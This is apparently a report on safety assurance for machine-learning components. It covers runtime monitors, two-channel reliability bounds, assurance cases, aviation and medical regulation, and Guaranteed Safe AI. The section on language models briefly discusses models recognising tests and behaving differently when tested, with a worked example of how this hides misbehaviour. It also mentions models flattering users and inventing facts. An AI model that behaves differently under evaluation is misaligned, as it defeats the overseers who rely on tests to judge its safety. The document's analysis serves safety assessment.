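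| Emergency brake plus guards that use learned perception | Only in the extra guards | Strong for the same hazards, with fewer emergency stops |

The emergency brake provides strong assurance, but only against a narrow range of accidents. A US study sorted accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, and braking for something straight ahead addresses only some of these. The American Automobile Association found that current emergency brakes help somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side-on collisions at junctions.

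Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a design borrowed from nuclear power stations, where a limitation system is designed to correct problems before the shutdown system has to act. In a shorter paper, they imagine a car whose main system mistakes an obstacle for a cardboard box that the car can drive over. The emergency brake would stop the car hard at the last moment. A separate learned safety system could detect an unidentified object earlier and change lanes. Engineers would only have to show that this middle layer makes emergency stops rare enough to tolerate, not that it is always right.

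Designers can also change the task so that a conventional guard is enough, for example by giving a shuttle its own fenced track. Where this isn't possible, Bloomfield and Rushby accept guards that use AI. They call for research into AI checkers that differ from the systems they monitor and can be shown to be more reliable. This moves their position towards the trustworthiness perspective, because someone then has to provide evidence about a learned component.

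### A backup that may be perfect

A simple guard also makes the probability of failure easier to calculate. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. They based it on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The station's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

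Let pA be the probability that channel A, the complex one, fails when needed. Let pB be the probability that channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. Then

P(system fails when needed) ≤ pA × pB

The proof takes three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system can't fail, so a failure requires both that A fails and that B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
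3. B's perfection doesn't vary from one situation to the next. Once the two probabilities are known, a failure of A on one occasion therefore doesn't change the probability that B is imperfect, and the probabilities can be multiplied.

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a one in 10,000 chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in ten million (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷). Modest statistical evidence about A can therefore support a much stronger claim about the whole system. About 3,000 randomly chosen demands without a failure are enough to support the one-in-1,000 figure with 95% confidence, and A could be a neural network.

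Multiplying the failure rates of two channels that are both known to be fallible doesn't reliably give the rate at which both fail, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. Suppose that 1% of situations are hard, and that each channel fails 10% of the time in those situations and never in others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands overall. Even if their failures within hard situations are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or once in 10,000. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give once in a million, which is 100 times too low.

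If the second of two learned detectors has mislabelled even one relevant test image, engineers know that it is imperfect. Its probability of being imperfect, pB, is then 1, so Littlewood and Rushby's bound on the system's probability of failure is pA, the first detector's own probability of failure. The second detector may still help in practice, but it doesn't lower the bound.

The result also makes demands on a conventional backup:

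- Engineers must have identified the right safety requirement, since a backup that perfectly meets the wrong one can still allow an accident.
- The channels must share very little equipment. A faulty sensor that feeds both could disable both.
- The evidence for perfection must be strong, such as a formal proof combined with extensive testing. If the final tests reveal even one failure, engineers have to replace the channel.

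Assessors can never be certain they have found every cause that could defeat both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for such causes, which makes the bound approximately C + pA × pB. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, in line with the limit recommended for British nuclear systems. With that value, the bound in the example rises from 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁵, and improving either channel would hardly lower it.

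Uncertainty about pA and pB causes a further problem, because an assessor who sees channel A fail may begin to doubt that the developers understood the requirements, and therefore doubt channel B as well. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) distinguishes this dependence between beliefs from dependence between the failures themselves. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a way to avoid estimating the dependence between beliefs. The assessor multiplies the two bounds and adds the two doubts, so someone who is 95% sure that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The remaining doubt of up to 15% may be too much for a regulator.

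### Needless takeovers

A monitor can also act when nothing is wrong. These false alarms are easy to underestimate because a monitor checks so often. If it checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, it will take over needlessly about every 28 hours. If a real emergency occurs once in 10,000 hours, there will be about 360 needless takeovers for each necessary one.

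The consequences of triggering a fallback unnecessarily depend on what the fallback does. An unnecessary reactor shutdown is expensive, while an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the risk from needless activations to the risk from missed emergencies, and a backup is worth having only if it removes more risk than it adds.

Attempts to prevent false alarms can also suppress real ones. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarms unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers probably did this to avoid false warnings. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and investigators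 recommended that the device always be able to trigger a warning.

Gentler interventions are less disruptive and keep the monitor active. The taxiing system could slow the aircraft before halting it, which gave the network time to recover and the monitors time to produce a more confident result. The F-16 software blended the pilot's commands with the fallback's, giving the fallback more weight as the aircraft approached the boundary. Both methods need time to take effect, so they suit gradual hazards better than sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

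### A partial answer to the "impossible" position

With runtime assurance, engineers can assure the system without assuring the component, which is a strong reply to the "impossible" position where it applies. They only have to specify the boundary, not interpret the network's weights or define everything it should do. Adversarial inputs and bad retraining can make the component useless, but they can't take the system past a boundary that the monitor enforces. One goal of ASTM F3269, the runtime assurance standard for drones, is to let developers change a complex component without having the whole aircraft recertified. Boiten, who objects to current AI, already makes an exception for this case.

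The reply requires a safe fallback that the monitor can trigger reliably and in time. A shuttle on a fenced track can stop, and simple sensors can measure its speed and position. An aircraft landing itself in fog may be able to climb away, but only if it still has enough height, speed and fuel, and something other than the landing network can detect that the approach has gone wrong.

For a pedestrian detector in a city, braking is usually an adequate fallback, but deciding when to brake is difficult. Engineers can assure a radar-based brake for some obstacles straight ahead at limited speeds. For a child about to run out from the pavement, the monitor would need to recognise the child and anticipate the movement, which takes the kind of learned perception that engineers were trying not to rely on. The "impossible" view therefore remains largely persuasive in such cases, unless the car drives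 slowly enough for the radar-based brake to stop it in time.

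## Building the assurance case and getting it accepted

Suppose the developers of a camera system for landing aircraft have test scores, proofs about the network, records of their data and a working monitor. A regulator still has to decide whether this evidence justifies using the system in a particular aircraft. Each piece depends on its own assumptions, and a strong result in one area may not make up for a gap in another. An assurance case sets out how the evidence fits together, so that a reviewer can find the gaps.

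### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case starts from a top claim, such as "this system is safe enough for this use". The argument divides this claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and divides those in turn until evidence, such as a test report or a proof, can support each one directly. A defeater is a stated reason why some part of the case might be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, have developed a stricter version called Assurance 2.0.

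In Assurance 2.0, each step of the argument should normally be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. Suppose developers argue that a network works in daylight because it works under clear skies and under cloud. That follows only if those two conditions cover all daylight, and the developers must state this as a separate claim. The claim is false, because daylight conditions also include fog and falling snow.

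Developers may use only five kinds of step. They can make a vague claim precise, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another, divide a claim into parts, calculate a value from other values, or attach evidence. Replacing one claim with another needs the most care, because engineers often do it to get from what they measured to what they want to know. In conventional software, "we tested to full MC/DC coverage and found no errors" can support "the program has no unreachable code", because there is an accepted theory about what such tests show. The same measurement supports very little about a neural network's behaviour, since one input can produce full coverage. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI evaluation generally lacks theories to justify this kind of step.

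They also want reviewers to ask how much a piece of evidence should change their minds, and whether it fits the opposite claim equally well. Suppose one claim is that a network gets one image in 1,000 wrong, and the rival claim is that it gets one in 100 wrong. The chance of getting through 100 test images without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, under the first claim and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, under the second. If the network makes no errors, a reviewer who had thought the two claims equally likely should be about 71% sure of the first. But if the test images are near copies of the training images, even a bad network will probably pass, so the result hardly helps to choose between the claims.

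An assurance case is finished when its developers have refuted every defeater or accepted it openly as a remaining risk, and can't think of any new information that would change their conclusion. Refuted defeaters stay in the file, so a reviewer with the same doubt can see how the developers answered it.

### A case for a runway system

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) works out the argument for a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. Each of three cameras feeds a neural network that estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline. A flight management system combines the estimates and directs the autopilot. Steering wrongly could be catastrophic, so the researchers, who work at GE companies, assumed Level A. The FAA sponsored the study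 but hasn't adopted it as policy.

The argument has to establish three "Overarching Properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as another way to approve software that existing standards don't suit:

- **Intent:** the stated requirements capture what the users want.
- **Correctness:** the system meets those requirements in all foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the requirements don't call for does no unacceptable harm.

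Innocuity is the hardest to show, because nobody can point to the unneeded parts of a network. Paul and colleagues therefore ask developers to list every way the network could contribute to harm, and to show that a requirement on the network, or on the equipment that receives its output, addresses each one. The argument depends on the list being complete, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to prove.

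They specify what developers must show and let them choose the evidence. The table outlines a short assurance case for their system, with the kinds of evidence developers could offer.

| Part of the case | Claim | Possible evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | In its operating domain, the system causes no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | All the claims below | Any serious doubt left unanswered below |
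| Operating domain | The network processes only images from the listed runways, light and weather | Tests of the filter that rejects unsuitable images | The filter may accept an unfamiliar image |
| Data | The estimates are accurate enough throughout the domain | Errors on 26,396 test images | All the images show one simulated runway |
| Proved property | Small changes in brightness never move the estimated position by more than half a metre | A network verifier's result | The proof covers only regions around chosen images |
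| Program | The flight computer runs the network that the engineers checked | Ordinary software checks | Conversion and rounding may change some outputs |
| Monitor | The aircraft detects wrong estimates in time to prevent harm | Proofs and tests of the flight management system | All three networks may make the same mistake |

The proof is feasible because the network is tiny. Its original developers wanted to analyse it with the verifier Marabou, so they shrank each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. This discards most of the detail, possibly including something the aircraft needs to avoid.

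The data claim is much weaker. The training data were 179,327 flight-simulator images of a single runway, all taken from a camera on the right wing, although the proposed system also has cameras on the nose and left wing. The network's error score was four to six times as high at night as in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud. A reviewer could reject the claim on these facts alone. The developers could collect more data or limit the system to daylight and one runway, but they would still need evidence that simulated images resemble real ones.

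The monitor may also miss a failure or report it late. Paul and colleagues require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If the networks learned from the same data, they may agree on the same wrong answer and trigger no warning. If they do disagree, the warning takes one second at ten cycles a second. In that time, an aircraft rolling at 60 metres a second travels 60 metres, and if it points three degrees away from the centreline, it drifts about three metres sideways. The researchers also classify the loss of steering as catastrophic, so a warning helps only if a pilot or an independent system can take over.

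Some gaps are visible without any knowledge of neural networks. The example requirements include computing the aircraft's angle to the centreline, but they set no limit on the error and omit the sideways distance. A network could meet them while giving useless estimates, which is a failure of Intent.

As with a two-channel system, a cautious reviewer can add up the remaining doubts. With a 1% doubt about each of the five supporting claims, the reviewer can be at least 95% confident in the conclusion. If the doubt about the data is 40% instead, that minimum falls to 56%, however good the proof is.

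This case therefore fails at Level A. The same system might be acceptable if it only displayed a suggested correction to a pilot steering by eye, because a wrong suggestion would usually do little harm. The developers would then need evidence that pilots notice bad suggestions and don't come to rely on the display.

### AMLAS and the problem of confirmation bias

Developers can base the argument about a learned component on AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a standard argument pattern that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning has drawn on AMLAS. Developers can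 use AMLAS mainly to decide what to argue about a learned component, and then apply the stricter tests in Assurance 2.0 to check whether the argument holds.

A template can also make it easier to fill in the boxes without thinking. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In the best-known example, a British military Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had undermined the work on it.

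Bloomfield and Rushby accept the criticism, and call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance. They propose that developers counter both by recording defeaters throughout the case and asking whether each piece of evidence would also be consistent with the system being unsafe. Other people can write a counter-case arguing for the opposite conclusion. Developers can also start from the claim "the system is unsafe" and try to refute it, a method called eliminative argumentation.

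These methods should help, but they depend on who raises the doubts. A team under pressure to deliver can list only the defeaters it already knows how to answer, and the finished case will still look sceptical. Independent reviewers are a stronger safeguard, provided they have the time and access to find problems themselves. Going back to checklists wouldn't remove the bias, since developers can complete one without asking whether it covers the real danger. For the most dangerous systems, Bloomfield and Rushby want compliance with rules, an argument about the system's behaviour and a search for its vulnerabilities.

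### What aviation authorities accept

European rules for AI in aviation are still in draft. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes the proposal's scope as AI that assists people (AI Level 1) or works in a team with them (AI Level 2), including supervised and unsupervised learning. These AI levels describe how people and the machine share the work, and are separate from software Levels A to E.

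Comments closed in March 2026. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA still had to respond to them, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. According to *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024), the rulemaking was due to run until the end of 2027.

On 3 June 2026, EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, which is non-binding guidance, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and AI Level 3 (advanced automation), where the person may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation.

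Companies can already apply under "special conditions", which EASA writes when its rules don't cover a new technology. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, a special condition for small aeroplanes, lists both the first Concept Paper and DO-178C, the ordinary software standard, as advisory material. EASA's initial policy excludes learned components at Levels A and B, and accepts only those trained offline on labelled examples.

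The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety instead starts with existing rules and low-risk uses, and adds new methods only where the old ones clearly fall short. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and initial approvals will cover only the fixed kind. An applicant and the FAA settle new questions through an issue paper, a written agreement about how one project will show that it complies.

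The two authorities also emphasise different evidence. EASA's learning assurance relies heavily on evidence of how developers handled the data and training. The FAA wants more focus on the finished network, and expects applicants to set requirements for its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes, and the completeness of its data. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work in the industry, fear that companies will have to pay for two sets of evidence if the authorities don't agree on a common process.

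The shared standard that was supposed to help, ARP6983 / ED-324 from the aviation standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The planned first issue covers only Levels C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for A and B. The title has also become more modest, changing from "process standard" in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) to "considerations" in the current version.

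### Approvals so far

There is no confirmed case of an authority certifying a learned component for a safety-critical function in civil aviation. The two projects that have come closest both give information to a pilot.

The first is Collins Aerospace's Level D network, which recommends cruising altitudes. Collins reached its agreement with the FAA on how to show compliance by supplying a description of the network and its operating domain, an account of its data and training, and test results. The resulting issue paper applies to several of the FAA's minimum standards for aircraft equipment, but Bezzecchi and colleagues don't report that the FAA later approved the product.

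The second is a camera system from Daedalean that spots other aircraft, called PilotEye on aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista on helicopters. It is aimed at Level C, so it is the more demanding test. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reported that the FAA and EASA had finished two of four audits and that certification was expected by the end of the year. That October, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) described its AI work to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities without mentioning an approval. Ryan's report that month did not mention one either.

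Learned components have flown in the tests in Florida and Washington state, but a test flight with a pilot ready to take over doesn't give a company permission to sell the system for everyday use. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, not software by itself, so approval depends on what the software does in a particular aircraft.

### Cars and medical devices

Learned components are already common in cars and medicine, where authorities ask for different evidence. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and don't need approval from the federal regulator, NHTSA, before they sell a new model. Waymo's taxis therefore went into service without a federal finding that their perception networks were safe enough. The National Academies committee notes that the FAA generally gets involved early in development, while NHTSA more often does so near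 the end. States can add their own conditions, such as the permits California requires for driverless cars.

ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in December 2024, describes something closer to the runway case. Carmakers who follow it derive safety requirements for an AI component, control its data, test it, monitor it in service and support the result with an assurance argument. The specification supplements the industry's existing safety standards. It is voluntary in the United States, so a learned component may be in use on American roads without such an argument.

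The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and often relies on performance tests. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. The evidence included a study of 900 patients at ten primary care clinics. The system correctly identified 87.4% of the patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

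The device missed about one in eight patients who had the disease. That failure rate would be far too high for a flight control, but it is more tolerable here because the disease usually progresses slowly, patients can be tested again, and many people with diabetes don't get regular eye examinations. A study of 900 patients is large enough to determine whether a device is this accurate.

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, mostly for medical images. Makers of most of them had to show that the new device was as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. A company can also submit a plan for future updates, including the tests that each update must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application each time. Retraining makes old evidence out of date, and these plans are a practical way to deal with that, as long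 as the tests would catch any new faults.

Many medical systems only advise a clinician, who stays responsible for the patient. The National Academies committee considers this inconsistent with the usual approach to safety-critical systems, in which developers show before deployment that the system is safe without relying on a person to step in. The committee wants developers of learned components to make that case before wide use, instead of leaving investigators to find problems after accidents.

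### How the two positions fare under the rules

None of these authorities bans learned components outright, but EASA excludes them at Levels A and B for now, which comes close to the "impossible" position for the most critical functions. It plans to revisit the limit as methods improve, so it does not treat the problem as unsolvable. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for some applications if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions.

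The "just software" position does better when risk is low. The FAA handled the Collins network within its existing process, and most AI medical devices go through the same routes as other devices. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes a participant named Ford who thinks engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and effect on safety, however they built it: "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance." American car rules largely fit this view, since they mostly set performance requirements for the vehicle.

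But aviation authorities require more than the old software standard. Even at Level D, Collins had to agree on new kinds of evidence about its data and network, and EASA's special condition puts AI guidance alongside DO-178C. The rules for cars and medical devices are a weaker test of the position because they rely less on showing that every part of a program follows from a written requirement. An authority can also accept a device because its benefits outweigh its errors, so acceptance doesn't show that anyone has verified the device to the standard required of a flight control.

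### Questions for a reviewer

EASA suggests questions that authorities can ask applicants about a system's purpose, data, human role and monitoring in service. It wants the amount of evidence to match both the risk and how much people rely on the system. The table adapts some of EASA's questions to an assurance case and adds others.

| Question | Sign of a weak case |
|---|---|
| What decision does the component influence, and what must nobody use it for? | The top claim is about "the AI", not a function in a particular system |
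| How does the system detect that it has left its operating domain? | The domain exists only in a document |
| What was new to the network in the final test? | The test images come from the same flights, streets or hospitals as the training images |
| Which property did the engineers prove, over what range of inputs and for which program? | The case describes the network as "formally verified" without giving the property |
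| Could one cause defeat both the component and its monitor? | Both use the same camera or learned from the same data |
| Can the person in charge notice an error and correct it in time? | The only answer is that the person remains responsible |
| Which version does each result apply to? | The developers have retrained the network since the tests |
| Which doubts remain, and who accepted them? | No doubts remain, or the developers raised all of them themselves |

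## The same steps for language models and agents

Most questions about an assurance case are meant for a component with one job. A runway detector finds runways, so engineers can say which errors matter, where the system will operate and what a good set of test images contains. A general-purpose model, such as a language model, has no single job. Developers train it to continue text one piece at a time and then to give useful answers, and users decide what to do with it. The same model may draft a letter and suggest a dose of medicine. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls such a model and acts on its output, for example by running commands, sending messages or operating equipment.

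The National Academies committee judged at the end of 2024 that these systems, which it calls foundation models, fell short of safety standards. One reason was that the models and their training data were so large that explaining an output, or tracing it to a cause, was virtually impossible. Others were that the models made up facts, bent their answers towards what the user seemed to want, and could be deliberately manipulated. But the committee, which did not focus on chatbots, thought the models' versatility could help in varied situations and noted that they were good at turning requirements written in ordinary language into formal ones.

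Since then, the models have become far more capable. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself. A human engineer would have needed an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. But the committee's worries remain. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved.

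### What carries over

Some of the steps for narrow components still work for a general-purpose model, but usually only after someone has fixed a particular use.

| Step | Narrow component | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Set a target | One function, with known ways to fail | A separate target for each use |
| Run ordinary software checks | They work on the code around the network | The same |
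| Prove properties of the network | Feasible for small networks with a specification | Out of reach at full size |
| Test on representative data | Samples from a stated operating domain | Only for a use with a stated domain |
| Add a monitor and a fallback | Works where the safety boundary is simple | The same, for actions that a monitor can block |
| Build an assurance case | The top claim is about one function | The top claim is about one use, or one kind of harm |

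The first step has to be defining the use, because the harm an error causes depends on it. *Science of Safe AI*, the report of a 2025 workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but more harmful in the home of someone who needs care. A hospital that uses a language model only to sort appointment requests can define an error, collect real requests and count the errors, which nobody can do for a model meant to answer whatever users may ask.

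Testing also assumes that a component behaves the same way in a test as in use. This assumption is easy to miss with narrow components such as a runway network, which has no means of behaving differently. A language model might behave differently, because the text of a test can contain signs that it is a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its own argument that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

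Test recognition can have a large effect on test results. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real case in 100, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. Engineers run 3,000 tests, which would normally be enough, if all passed, to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. The model fails to recognise only about 150 of them, so only those can expose the misbehaviour. The chance that all 150 go well is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%, even though the model's failure rate is ten times the target. Without test recognition, its chance of passing all 3,000 tests would be less than one in a trillion.

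The target is harder to reach for agents because they take many steps. If each step has a 1% chance of a serious error, and errors are independent, an agent will make at least one serious error in 63% of 100-step tasks. To bring that down to 1%, the error rate per step has to fall to about one in 10,000.

Proving properties of a model's weights is the least promising step. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is still far too large for formal tools to verify usefully. The transformers in the 2026 verification competition had at most 76,000 parameters, and the best tool still failed on more than a third of the questions about them. Hatfield-Dodds also said that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real model. That is too sweeping for small networks,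 where a safety margin can often allow for the rounding error, but nobody has a practical way to calculate such a margin for billions of weights.

Engineers also have little worth proving about a language model. They could state and prove that the probability the model assigns to each possible next word lies between 0 and 1, but the proof would not show whether the words are safe to act on.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

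A proof about a model has to cover every input in a stated set, but a user often needs to know only that one answer is right. If someone asks a language model for the factors of 8,051 and it answers 83 and 97, a single multiplication shows that the answer is right. This check works regardless of how many weights the model has, how it found the answer or whether it gets the next question wrong.

This turns an unreliable component into a source of proposals. A checker lets the good ones through and rejects the rest, so a bad model wastes time without causing harm, as long as the system can manage without an answer. The design is close to runtime assurance and has a similar weakness, since the checker needs something to check against. *Science of Safe AI* points out that monitoring a system in operation is harder because the right answer is usually unknown at that moment. A checker can multiply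 proposed factors of 8,051 to see if they are right, but it has no similar calculation for whether a summary of a patient's notes left out something important.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes applying output checking to powerful AI in the physical world. Nora Ammann, who later became director of the British programme, summarises and defends the idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The AI doesn't act on the world directly. Its outputs pass through three components:

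- A **world model** describes what could happen as a result of each output.
- A **safety specification** defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- A **verifier** checks that, according to the world model, the output meets the specification.

Suppose an agent controls the heater of a chemical tank that must stay below 50°C. In the world model, the tank starts between 15 and 18 degrees and the heater adds between 1 and 3 degrees a minute. The agent proposes ten minutes of heating. The verifier calculates the worst case, 18 + 10 × 3 = 48 degrees, and allows it. If the agent proposes 12 minutes, the worst case is 54 degrees and the verifier refuses. The refusal may be unnecessary, because the tank would reach at most 42 degrees if the heater actually added 2 degrees a minute.

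Ammann distinguishes three kinds of guarantee. A proof can establish a fact, for example that two pumps never run at the same time. It can put a firm upper limit on a probability, for example that a part has at most a 1% chance of overheating. Or it can show that a calculation would approach the right limit if it ran long enough, which is weaker because nobody knows how close the calculation has come when it stops.

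### The map and the territory

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that such proofs are about a simplified model, not the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had guarantees that its onboard software would run as designed, but none that the spacecraft would land, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the three components shift the problem to showing that the world model matches reality, and would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

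In the tank example, a fault might make the heater add 4 degrees a minute. Ten minutes of heating could then take the tank to 58 degrees, although the verifier had proved that it would stay below 50. The proof's reasoning would still be correct, but its assumption about the heater would be false.

Ammann replies that a world model can be right without being exact. It has to be a sound over-approximation, meaning it must include everything that could happen and may include things that couldn't. This also answers Dickson's concern that a proof would need complete data about the starting conditions, since a range is enough. Engineers worried about faulty heaters can widen their range of heating rates to between 1 and 4 degrees a minute. The verifier would then allow seven whole minutes of heating instead of ten, and the tank would be safe with either heater.

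The reply is correct, and it is probably sufficient for a tank. But a cautious world model restricts what the system may do, and the restrictions grow quickly in open environments. If the model of a city street included every movement a pedestrian could make, a car would not be allowed to drive past anyone at normal speed. Engineers have to exclude the very unlikely movements, and then they need evidence about how unlikely those are. Proof can't supply that evidence, so they have to observe people, and the verifier's certainty then depends on statistics, with the usual limits of sampling.

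A safety proof requires a sound model, which is much harder to build than a useful one, as Ammann's own example shows. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, but simulating it with three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified how much the spring model can differ from the real contact.

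Dickson also doubts that guarantees could cover more than short periods. Ammann answers that short periods may be enough if the AI must pass a new check before it continues. In one design, the verifier only has to show that a simple backup controller could still recover the system at each of the next couple of steps. This is runtime assurance again, and it works for the tank because someone can switch off the heater. It doesn't help with actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a secret.

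The proposal looks weakest in biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggested requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that whatever they make is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds estimated that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. The number isn't a serious forecast, but the proof would be very hard to produce. A machine could easily compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences, but to prove the order safe for people, someone would first have to specify every effect that a new sequence might have in any human body, which nobody can do.

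Defenders of provable safety also reply that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved, instead of trying to prove things about existing systems. This is good advice for software, and it answers most worries about undecidability. But those engineers didn't design human bodies, city streets or the millions of servers that an agent can contact. An ordinary-looking request from an agent might set off an unknown bug in someone else's server. To rule this out, the world model would have to contain the code of every server the agent might reach.

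Ammann says the approach deserves serious investment, without claiming that it will certainly work, and points out that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world. With Guaranteed Safe AI, these assumptions are at least written down, so reviewers can challenge them. This is an advantage over an unexplained test score, although the assumptions can still be false.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

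Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a practical trial of these ideas since mid-2024. The original aim was to show frontier AI doing valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and is due to end in late 2027.

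In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled a strand of work on specialised AI that would use the verification tools, because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the same skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools themselves. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

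ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has described what it hopes they will achieve but has not yet reported results.

The agency gave speed and urgency as its reasons for the change, since attackers are also getting better AI. It hasn't said that the physical applications failed. The first round of those projects continues, including one whose team has interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply business and built mathematical models of their supply chains. But the programme will now produce less evidence on whether anyone can build a trustworthy world model of a complicated physical setting, which is what critics doubted most.

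### Cheap proofs

In mathematics and software, AI has begun to take over the work of finding proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes an early example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People translated the problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and AlphaProof then searched for proofs in Lean.

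A small program checks the proofs AlphaProof finds, as with the certificates that some network verifiers produce. Nobody has to trust AlphaProof itself, so its search can be enormous and unreliable without letting a false proof through. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple notes that this makes a proof much harder to game than a set of tests, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong on inputs the tests don't cover.

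The same division of labour can help with controllers. Engineers can ask an AI to search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that implies the property they want. Suppose a vehicle is x metres from its intended line, and take V = x² as a measure of the error. If someone can prove that each control step leaves the vehicle at most 0.8x metres from the line, then each step reduces V to at most 0.64 of its previous value. A vehicle that starts 10 metres away will be within about 1.1 metres after ten steps. The proof depends on a model of how the vehicle responds to steering. Ammann hopes that AI will learn such certificates for systems too complex for people to analyse by hand.

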